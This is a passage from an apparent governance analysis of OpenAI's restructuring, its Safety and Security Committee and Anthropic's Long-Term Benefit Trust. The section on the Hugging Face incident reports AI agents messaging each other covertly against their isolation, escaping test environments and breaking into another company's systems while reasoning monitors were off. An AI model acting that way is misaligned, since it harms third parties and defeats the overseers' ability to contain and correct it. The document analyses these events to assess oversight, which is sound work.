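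The Foundation's stake also affects its independence. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed. But as OpenAI describes it, the payout depends on the share price after 15 years, so delaying one model by a few months would hardly affect it. The ordinary shares look like the bigger problem. At the closing valuation, a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost the Foundation $13 billion, so it could lose heavily if its own committee stopped a major release.

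### What the Class N shares protect

The Foundation's control rests on OpenAI's Class N shares, which are separate from its 26 per cent stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone can appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds these shares. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

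1. amend its corporate governance guidelines;
2. amend the charter article that states the mission;
3. sell material assets or agree to a "deemed liquidation event", a term that usually covers mergers and changes of control;
4. issue more Class N shares;
5. create or issue other shares that vote on the election of directors, with some exceptions for Class B common stock;
6. change the charter or bylaws, including through a merger, in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N shares.

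The reference to mergers closes the gap in Delaware's default protection for special shares. The word "disproportionately" leaves a smaller gap, since a change that hurt all stockholders equally might not need approval under the sixth item. The other items would probably cover the most dangerous changes.

The greater weakness is that the memorandum lets the Foundation's own board decide to give up the shares. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for OpenAI Group or a material reduction in the Class N rights. Giving up the shares altogether would presumably count as a change of control. Delaware's statement requires similar notice. Notice gives an attorney general time to go to court, but neither document gives either attorney general a veto.

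### Who can remove a director

The Foundation's power to remove directors is not exclusive. Both attorneys general describe its power to appoint directors as "sole" but don't use that word for its power to remove them. Transformer and Obsolete missed the distinction and reported that only the Foundation can remove directors.

The coalition Not For Private Gain, citing the charter, reports that stockholders can also remove OpenAI Group's directors by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than one-third of the board in any twelve months. If the two-thirds vote can remove directors without cause, as the coalition's account implies, the charter gave investors a right that Delaware's default rule would have reserved for the Foundation.

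The right would be hard to use. Suppose each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 per cent against a removal. The other stockholders hold 74 per cent and need 66.7 per cent, so the holders of about 90 per cent of their shares would have to agree. They could not succeed without Microsoft. New share issues make removal somewhat easier because they shrink the Foundation's percentage. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. If the Foundation bought none of those shares, its stake fell to about 22 per cent, and the holders of about 86 per cent of the other shares would now be enough.

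If stockholders voted to remove directors, the Foundation would fill the vacancies. OpenAI Group's board grew to nine in July 2026, so hostile stockholders could remove three directors a year, but the Foundation could replace them with three who hold the same views. The right to remove directors is probably more useful as a threat, since a director who expects to lose the seat over an unpopular safety decision may be less willing to make it.

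Dismissing the chief executive has apparently become harder as well. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough before. There are eight non-employee directors, so three can now block a dismissal. This account calls for some caution because it is a second-hand report of one side's evidence in a lawsuit, an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. If it is right, the Foundation could still replace the directors who blocked a dismissal and have the new board vote, but that would take longer than the video call of November 2023 and give the chief executive time to organise.

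### The rule that only the mission counts

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter requires the directors to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Because the Foundation is a stockholder, the rule appears to stop directors from considering the $13 billion the Foundation might lose in the example above.

The rule's reach depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. It covers all decisions of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Foundation board committee that oversees safety, and OpenAI Group's decisions on the same matters. Beyond that, OpenAI has not explained how it interprets the phrase. Holding back a dangerous model clearly qualifies. Hiring fewer safety researchers, or signing a contract committing the company to a launch date, could be treated as ordinary business even though it might affect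 safety just as much. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying.

The memorandum bases the rule on section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which lets a charter restrict the board's authority to manage the company. But a stockholder might argue that a charter cannot remove the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests. That argument seems unlikely to succeed against a rule that two attorneys general demanded, though no court has ruled on it in OpenAI's case.

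### A committee's veto over another company

The SSC belongs to the Foundation, which is a separate corporation from OpenAI Group. A committee of one corporation's board has no automatic authority over another corporation, even a subsidiary. The memorandum therefore required a contract between the two corporations giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

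Before the summer of 2024, such a contract might not have been valid. In February of that year, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled against a stockholder agreement that required the bank Moelis to get its founder's approval for a long list of corporate decisions. The court held that restrictions so broad conflicted with section 141(a) unless the company put them in its charter. Delaware's legislature responded that summer with section 122(18), which allows a company to promise its stockholders that it will not take certain actions without the approval of a named person or body. The contract seems to fit this section well, since the Foundation is a stockholder and the SSC is a body.

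A contract is still a weaker basis for a veto than a charter. If the two conflict, the charter takes precedence, and directors who carry out the contract still owe their usual fiduciary duties. OpenAI Group and the Foundation can amend the contract by agreement. They have to send California any material amendment "promptly", which could mean after making it, though the Foundation must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. If OpenAI Group broke the contract, the Foundation would have to enforce it against a company that most of the Foundation's directors help to run. A bankruptcy court might treat a contractual veto differently from one in the charter.

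According to Not For Private Gain (2026), neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority had been published as of September 2026. The memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but outsiders can learn little from this because they do not know what that practice was.

### Two boards with almost the same people

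When the restructuring closed, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC. The memorandum bars the committee's chair from OpenAI Group's board but allows the chair to observe all its meetings and receive everything its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on safety. This access is a large improvement on November 2022, when Toner learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

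The Foundation can also ask OpenAI Group for staff, research and access to models, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, the Foundation can get most of the help it needs to check what executives tell it. But as of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business.

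The overlap between the two boards creates a problem that information rights cannot solve. A director may vote at OpenAI Group to approve an ambitious revenue plan, then vote at the Foundation the next day on whether to replace the people who approved it. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain, argued that the overlap seriously undermines the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the result was better than he had expected, because directors on both boards still owe a duty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, and the attorneys general can enforce it. Both may be right, since a legal duty can deter flagrant disloyalty but does not necessarily make directors tough critics of a plan they helped to write.

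OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The attorneys general accepted most of it but gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides the committee's chair, serve only on the Foundation's board. By September 2026 OpenAI had not named that director, and the deadline was in late October. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards, and each runs a company that OpenAI's website profiles as a customer. Even with a second Foundation-only director, eight of the Foundation's ten directors would serve on both boards if nothing else changed.

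The memorandum also requires a majority of OpenAI Group's board to be independent, and only independent directors may sit on its committees for audit and risk, for compensation, and for nominations and governance. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have interests that could compromise their judgment, but OpenAI Group's board decides who meets the second requirement. Obsolete questioned whether four of the eight directors at closing were independent. One was Altman, an employee whom OpenAI does not claim is independent. The others were Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, whose businesses buy from OpenAI or could profit from its growth. Directors on both boards must take annual training in their duties, taught by outside lawyers and by the chief compliance officer of OpenAI Group, the company the directors oversee.

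### How far the attorneys general can enforce the deal

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That goes a little far, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, although the dismissal did not last. Kolter has since testified that the SSC formally requested delays to two models. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

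Bonta and Jennings answered their critics mainly by promising to keep watching OpenAI. In California, a signed memorandum of agreement backs that promise. Neither side can end it alone, and the San Francisco Superior Court would hear any dispute. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and OpenAI Group's senior staff must be available every quarter. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its mission at least annually, which is more than Delaware law requires. If OpenAI proposes one of the changes that require 21 days' notice, Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

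Officials would find some of these terms easier to enforce than others. A missed deadline for appointing a director is obvious, but a court would struggle to tell whether directors who approved a model's release had secretly thought about revenue. Not For Private Gain suggested that the attorneys general require the SSC to record its reasons for important decisions. An investigator could then test those reasons, though directors would probably tailor them if they knew an official might read them.

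### The end of *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's lawsuit was the last serious attempt to undo the restructuring. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and unwind the new structure. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to find that he had sued too late. He had known about the conduct as early as 2021 but did not sue until 2024. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims.

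The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable trust. Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. California had already refused him relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. Unless his appeal succeeds, enforcing the mission is mostly up to the two attorneys general. They have agreed not to object to the restructuring as long as OpenAI keeps its commitments.

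### OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement, the document a US company needs before it can list its shares. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had not decided on timing. AP's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* reported that by late October OpenAI planned to list in 2027. Because the draft is confidential, the public cannot see what it proposes for the Foundation's rights. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contract would survive a listing.

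A company can list on a stock exchange while keeping a special class of shares, such as OpenAI Group's Class N shares, and the Foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on its percentage of the stock. A listing does not by itself need the Foundation's approval. But if new investors wanted to elect directors, OpenAI Group would have to create shares with that right or weaken the Class N shares, and either step would need the Foundation's written consent. Weakening the Class N shares would also require notice to the attorneys general.

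OpenAI reportedly expects its spending to exceed its revenue by nearly $280 billion between 2026 and 2030, so investors will have many more chances to set conditions. If they offer a higher share price in return for the Foundation giving up some of its power, the Foundation's directors will decide whether to agree. Most of those directors also help to run the company that needs the money, and agreeing would raise the value of the Foundation's own stake.

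## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee at work, 2025 to 2026

The Foundation's most direct power over OpenAI's models belongs to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require the company to halt a release. The committee has formally asked for a delay at least twice. But OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew about the warning signs that staff saw in May and June 2026, weeks before the company's AI agents broke into another company's systems.

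### From an advisory group to a committee with a veto

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, shortly after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. They had jointly led the team that worked on the dangers of much more capable AI. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". The committee could only advise, and OpenAI (2024) gave it 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Its first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, so the chief executive was helping to advise the board on how well his own company handled safety. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

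In September 2024 OpenAI turned the group into an independent oversight committee of the board, without Altman or Taylor. Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. Executives would now brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee could delay a launch until they had dealt with its concerns. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reports that the committee would exercise this power "alongside the full board", so it is unclear whether the committee could at first act alone. The 2025 conditions are clearer because they give the approval right to the committee itself.

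Paul Christiano, the newest member, joined the committee and the Foundation's board in September 2026. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and model evaluations.

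In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by what they can verify.

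The announcement of Christiano's appointment names only two committee members, him and Kolter. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were still on the Foundation's board in September 2026. If those three have also stayed on the committee and nobody else has joined, it has five members.

### What the six questions turn up

The committee's authority comes from a unanimous written consent, a resolution that all the nonprofit's directors sign without a meeting. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not published the consent or the committee's contract with OpenAI Group, so what follows is partly inference.

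| Question | Answer | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The Foundation's board | Whether members need any particular expertise |
| Who can remove them? | Presumably the Foundation's board | Whether it needs a reason or a special vote |
| Who pays them and their staff? | The Foundation's board would normally set directors' pay; OpenAI Group must supply staff and resources free of charge | What OpenAI Group has supplied |
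| What must executives tell them, and how early? | The safety evaluations of major models; the chair also gets what OpenAI Group's directors get, plus anything else they get on safety | Whether executives must report incidents, and how quickly |
| What can they stop? | Releases, and other OpenAI Group actions on safety and security | How far this reaches into training and internal testing |
| Who can change the rules? | The Foundation's board, with OpenAI Group's agreement for the contract | How the two documents divide the committee's powers |

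Investors have no direct control over the committee. Stockholders can remove OpenAI Group's directors by a two-thirds vote, but Kolter and Christiano neither sit nor vote on that board, and the other three committee members would keep their positions at the Foundation if removed. The Foundation's own directors, nine of whom also help run OpenAI Group, are best placed to weaken the committee. They could do so by signing another written consent, but they would have to notify California's attorney general before making a material change.

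Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI could settle what counts as a "safety and security" decision by publishing the relevant lines of the contract. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the committee had to approve decisions such as OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, or whether anyone asked it to.

### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee's power works in practice is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and this had also held up a model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

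Kolter gave this account under oath, which lends it some credibility. But he was describing his own committee's work at a trial where OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, so he had some interest in making the committee sound effective. The part about information requests is probably more telling, because a committee that gets its data before it signs off is doing ordinary oversight. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* likewise describes the committee as able to take time to resolve ambiguities.

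OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. Kolter's words are consistent with either a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month wait that let a competitor launch first. Only the second would be much evidence that the committee can withstand commercial pressure. The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because executives have little reason to resist a delay that does them almost no harm.

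The committee has had some power to delay launches since September 2024, so one or both of the formal requests may predate the October 2025 restructuring. If so, they are evidence about a nonprofit with full control of the business, and weaker evidence about a committee that relies on a contract with a separate company.

### What staff knew before the Hugging Face incident

A release is the easiest decision for a committee to oversee, because it has a date and executives know whose approval they need. The incident of July 2026 began in internal testing. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The dates that bear on oversight, most of them from Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, are these:

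- **12 May:** Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages on an improvised board. A team noticed such messages that month but did not understand their significance.
- **27 June:** OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** Agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then patched.
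- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed that it had suffered an intrusion. The attack had ended three days earlier.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, and said that the SSC would oversee its investigation.

The advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July were safety decisions in the ordinary sense, so under OpenAI Group's charter, whoever made them should have considered only the mission. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone put either decision to the committee, or when the committee first heard about the messages, the suspicious activity or the crashed server. According to the announcement of 21 July, the committee had a role in the investigation afterwards, but this doesn't establish whether it was involved in the decisions themselves.

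Perhaps nobody told the committee. That seems the more likely explanation for May, since the staff who saw the messages did not understand what they meant. Kolter's right to information would not have helped much, because it mainly entitles him to what OpenAI Group's directors receive, and they may have received nothing either. One OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so there was material for a report.

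The committee may instead have heard about the problem in June or early July and accepted the staff's advice. If so, it had adequate access to information, and the weakness was in its judgment or its ability to question technical advice. More independent staff would help in either case, but a rule requiring prompt incident reports would fix the problem only if the committee had not been told.

No reporting rule would have made a difference during the attack itself, because executives could not have briefed the committee on something they had not noticed. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and it has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

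Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. That may be right, but the known facts fit carelessness at least as well as a decision to put profit ahead of safety. Proving a breach would require evidence of what the decision-makers were weighing when they let the evaluation continue. The incident is much stronger evidence that oversight did not reach internal testing.

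On 20 September, another agent escaped its test environment during a training run. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours, until human reviewers stepped in. A committee of directors can't realistically convene that quickly, but OpenAI's could require in advance that such a run stop automatically. Its existing powers seem broad enough for that.

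### California sues the Foundation as well as the company

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the restructuring, sued OpenAI Group and the Foundation over the incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, and that it tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". The complaint's opening refers to both defendants together as "OpenAI", so it does not separate the actions of the Foundation's directors from those of the company's managers.

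California says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported 27 such incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the figure of 80 refers to cases the company reported, not confirmed attacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem all the major developers had found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

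The claims rest on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so a ruling would not directly decide whether OpenAI has kept its 2025 promises. The fines could also be small. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which comes to $400,000 if a court counts 80 incidents as one violation each, though it could count many more. An injunction that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company. The most useful result for judging oversight may be documents and testimony about what the committee learned and when.

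### Part-time members without known staff

All the SSC's members are part-time directors. Kolter is a professor, D'Angelo runs a company and Christiano has a government role. They oversee a developer that runs many evaluations at once, so they depend heavily on whoever prepares their briefing papers.

The Foundation had no known oversight staff as of September 2026. It made its first full-time hires in March, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that it was also looking for an executive director to oversee its grants. The Foundation had not appointed a chief executive by September.

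Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the *Musk v. Altman* trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, called it a "grantmaking organization", and said that OpenAI Group is the part that "does AI research and ensures safety". Not For Private Gain says this is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's oversight role. Taylor was answering a question about research, and a foundation can supervise safety work without doing any itself. But it still needs people who can judge that work, and Taylor did not mention any such people.

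The committee also relies on the company's own safety staff, whose ranks have been unstable. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, the last shortly before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. With each such change, the committee may lose someone who knew what information it needed.

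OpenAI has come closest to answering concerns about the committee's capacity with Christiano's appointment, which Taylor said would strengthen the committee's work. In November the company also announced that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Researchers told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was much narrower than Altman had promised. OpenAI answered that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. If the assessors reported to the SSC, they could give it information that had not passed through management.

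### Overlapping boards and business ties

The Foundation has 11 directors, counting Christiano, and nine of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The committee is better balanced if its members are the five people named above, since Kolter and Christiano serve only the Foundation and the other three sit on both boards. Those three can still outvote Kolter and Christiano.

Critics' complaints about business ties also apply less to the committee than to the full board. Not For Private Gain lists six directors with business ties to OpenAI or its market, and D'Angelo is the only one of them known to have served on the committee since Altman and Taylor left it. His company, Quora, runs a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that he, Altman and Brockman hold personal stakes in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two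 months after the deal with California.

A customer that sells access to new models gains when they come out, and a supplier gains when OpenAI grows. Neither tie proves that D'Angelo would favour a launch, and he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, when he already ran Quora. A policy that made him step aside from some decisions would address much of the concern, but it would leave four people to make them. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

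OpenAI describes every Foundation director on its June 2026 list except Altman as independent. That is defensible if "independent" means independent of management. Much of the argument arises because critics use the word to mean independent of OpenAI's commercial success.

Some of the critics have interests of their own. Tyler Whitmer, who signed Not For Private Gain's report, is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against OpenAI and four other AI developers. The report's factual claims mostly cite trial transcripts, OpenAI's posts and press coverage, so readers can check them. The suspicions it raises about what happened in private deserve a bit more caution.

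### The 2025 conditions after one year

Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on 20 conditions in September 2026. It rated five "compliant" and eight "presumed compliant", usually because nothing public suggested a breach. It had doubts about five, and two were not yet due. Outsiders can't see most of what the attorneys general negotiated. For example, nothing is public about how often OpenAI's leaders have met Bonta's staff.

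OpenAI has since met one of the two pending conditions by appointing Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. He is the second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, and he is a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum. That is accurate for the full board, but putting him on the SSC did more for oversight than the condition required.

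The other pending condition was OpenAI Group's first annual report on its mission, due around late October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by September, and it is unclear whether it had by December. A useful report would cover when the committee has delayed a model and what staff it has.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, was also out of date. The company had last revised it in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it did not mention the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a release. OpenAI had also left the safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities to a later update. On 1 September 2026 it designated its Astra model as critical in cybersecurity without having published that update, although it had promised one on 18 August. It is unclear whether the revision appeared before December.

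In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework of this type. But the new policy mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, and it omits the older policy's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level. The older policy's stricter promises therefore have less legal force, and enforcing them falls largely to the SSC.

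The coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the deal before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project.

### Who paused work on Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training and evaluation of its Astra model because the model might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity. The work could resume once it met stricter security requirements. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and planned to release Astra soon. Not For Private Gain attributes the pause to the company and mentions no role for the SSC, so it is unclear whether management chose to pause or the committee required it.

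If the committee required the pause, that would show that its authority covers training and internal testing. The two formal delays do not show this. If management acted first, the committee may still have influenced the decision, since executives who expect a refusal have a reason not to ask for approval. Executives may also have been responding to the Hugging Face incident, which had happened only weeks earlier. The committee's minutes might clarify why the pause happened, but OpenAI would have to release them, either voluntarily or under a court order.

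## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock market listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. It cannot stop a model release itself, but the directors can. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a model release but does not choose who runs the company. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, critics mostly asked whether stockholders could abolish the trust and why it so often left seats empty.

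### The design of 2023

Anthropic first wrote an oversight body, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. Anthropic then revised the committee's legal structure, searched for members, and in 2023 announced it as a purpose trust under Delaware law.

Anthropic's argument for the trust starts with externalities, the costs and benefits that a business creates for people who have no contract with it. The general public can't negotiate with Anthropic the way customers and suppliers can, and Anthropic expected AI to affect the public on an unusual scale. Although Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, only stockholders can replace a director who ignores the public's interests, so it created the trust to be a stockholder with no interest in profit.

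The trust holds Anthropic's Class T shares. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the trust, describe the shares' financial value as very small. The shares would let the trust elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic said it started slowly because it wanted time to correct an untried structure and because young companies often work best with few people to satisfy.

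Anthropic promised that the trust would choose a majority of the board within four years. For the post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman (2024) obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and found that the trust would gain this majority much sooner, in November 2024. A comment on the post quotes the rule, which set the date at the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion.

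The trustees' purpose mirrors the company's, so they must see that Anthropic combines making a profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. Safety is therefore only one of their concerns. Anthropic did not expect them to get involved in ordinary commercial strategy. As an example of their role, it described making sure that leaders have incentives to check future models for catastrophic risks, even if a rival might launch first.

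The six questions have these answers for the trust as a private company's overseer:

1. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. The trustees now elect their own successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive.
2. Terms last one year, so the other trustees can decline to re-elect a colleague. Anthropic has not published any rule for removing a trustee mid-term.
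3. Trustees own no equity in Anthropic and receive pay only for their time and service, according to Anthropic's announcement of a 2026 appointment. The amounts are not public.
4. Trustees can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. It must also give the trust advance notice of certain major actions.
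5. The founding documents give trustees no direct power to stop anything. They have to act through the directors they elect.
6. The trustees and the stockholders can change the rules together. Until the trust could elect a majority, the trustees and the board could also do so. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can do it alone.

Anthropic's answer to the fourth question is better than OpenAI's was in 2023, when the board had no published right to be told anything. But some of the notice periods are short. Stein-Perlman found that the trust gets only five calendar days' warning before a sale or transfer of half or more of the voting power. The trustees would have only that long to persuade their directors to act or find replacements who would.

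The trust agreement also allows the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough, to enforce the trust in court. Those who can sue the trustees are therefore mostly those the trustees are supposed to check. Stein-Perlman at first saw this as a possible loophole. He later reported that an independent person had told him it was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, though he had not verified this. Delaware law doesn't require the drafter of a trust to give investors the power to enforce it.

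### The stockholders' power to change the trust

Anthropic and its lawyers call the last route in the sixth answer, which requires a supermajority, a "failsafe". They reason that the trust is an experiment and that few people get such a thing right the first time. They also wanted to stop anyone from easily undoing the trust when the stakes were high, so the required supermajority increases over time, as Anthropic gains experience and its models become more powerful.

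This is a reasonable argument for allowing amendments to the trust, but a weaker one for allowing them without the trustees' consent. If the trustees agree that the design has a flaw, they can consent to fixing it, so the override is needed only when they disagree or have stopped functioning. Morley and colleagues acknowledge that the override also protects stockholders' interests.

The charter that Stein-Perlman obtained sets out how much stockholder support a change to the trust's rights requires. There are two ways to reach the threshold, and both became harder in November 2025:

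- **Before November 2025:** either 75 per cent of all votes, or a majority in each of three groups, namely the founders' voting common stock, the Series A preferred stock (from an early funding round) and the other voting preferred stock.
- **Since November 2025:** either 85 per cent of all votes, or 75 per cent of the founders' stock, 50 per cent of the Series A stock and 75 per cent of the other voting preferred stock.

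The trust's own votes don't count towards the percentages of all votes. The group-by-group route can need far less support than the headline figure suggests. Suppose the founders held 30 per cent of the votes, Series A investors 10 per cent, other preferred investors 40 per cent and employees 20 per cent. The group route would have needed just over 40 per cent of all votes under the first rule and 57.5 per cent under the second. Employees would have had no say in this route unless they also held shares in one of the three groups.

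In the same example, investors could not reach the threshold by either route without the founders. The group route requires three-quarters of the founders' stock, and the founders' 30 per cent is enough to block the 85 per cent route. The real split of votes in the private company is unknown, but discussion of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) revealed that an Anthropic lawyer had told *TIME* that Amazon and Google, two of its largest investors, held no voting shares. The holders of the Series B stock, most of which was bought by the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, held no voting shares either.

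Changing the trust's rights in the charter also required the approval of at least 75 per cent of the board, or six directors on a board of seven. If the trust had elected four of the seven, at least three of those four would have had to vote to weaken it.

These hurdles may apply in addition to the trust's consent, so they do not by themselves establish that stockholders could override the trust through the charter. Stein-Perlman noticed that another article seemed to forbid Anthropic from weakening the trust while the Class T stock existed, though he suspected he had misread it.

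A later analysis by the pseudonymous writer loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), supports that interpretation. The writer found nothing in Anthropic's charter, as amended in September 2026, that would let other stockholders override the trust. The charter allows the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. From this, loops inferred that the mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

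The inference seems right, because the trust's designers say that an override exists. They also say that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts all follow one set of amendment procedures, so the trust agreement may well use the same percentages. If it does, stockholders who reached those percentages could perhaps rewrite the agreement, install friendlier trustees and get the consent that the charter requires. The charter's protections would then depend on the trust agreement, which outsiders cannot read. All of this describes the private company, before the Class F share gave the co-founders' company 50.1 per cent of the general stockholder vote.

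### Who the trust has appointed

The first trustees were Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl of the development nonprofit Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US. The table lists the trust's membership and its choices for Anthropic's board from then on. It includes Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief, as one of the trust's directors, as loops does.

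| Date | What happened | Trust's directors in office | Trustees in office, of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves the trust | 0 | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves the trust | 0 | 3 |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, joins the board | 1 | 3 |
| November 2024 | The trust can now elect a majority | 1 | 3 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins the board | 2 | 3 |
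| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, joins the trust | 2 | 4 |
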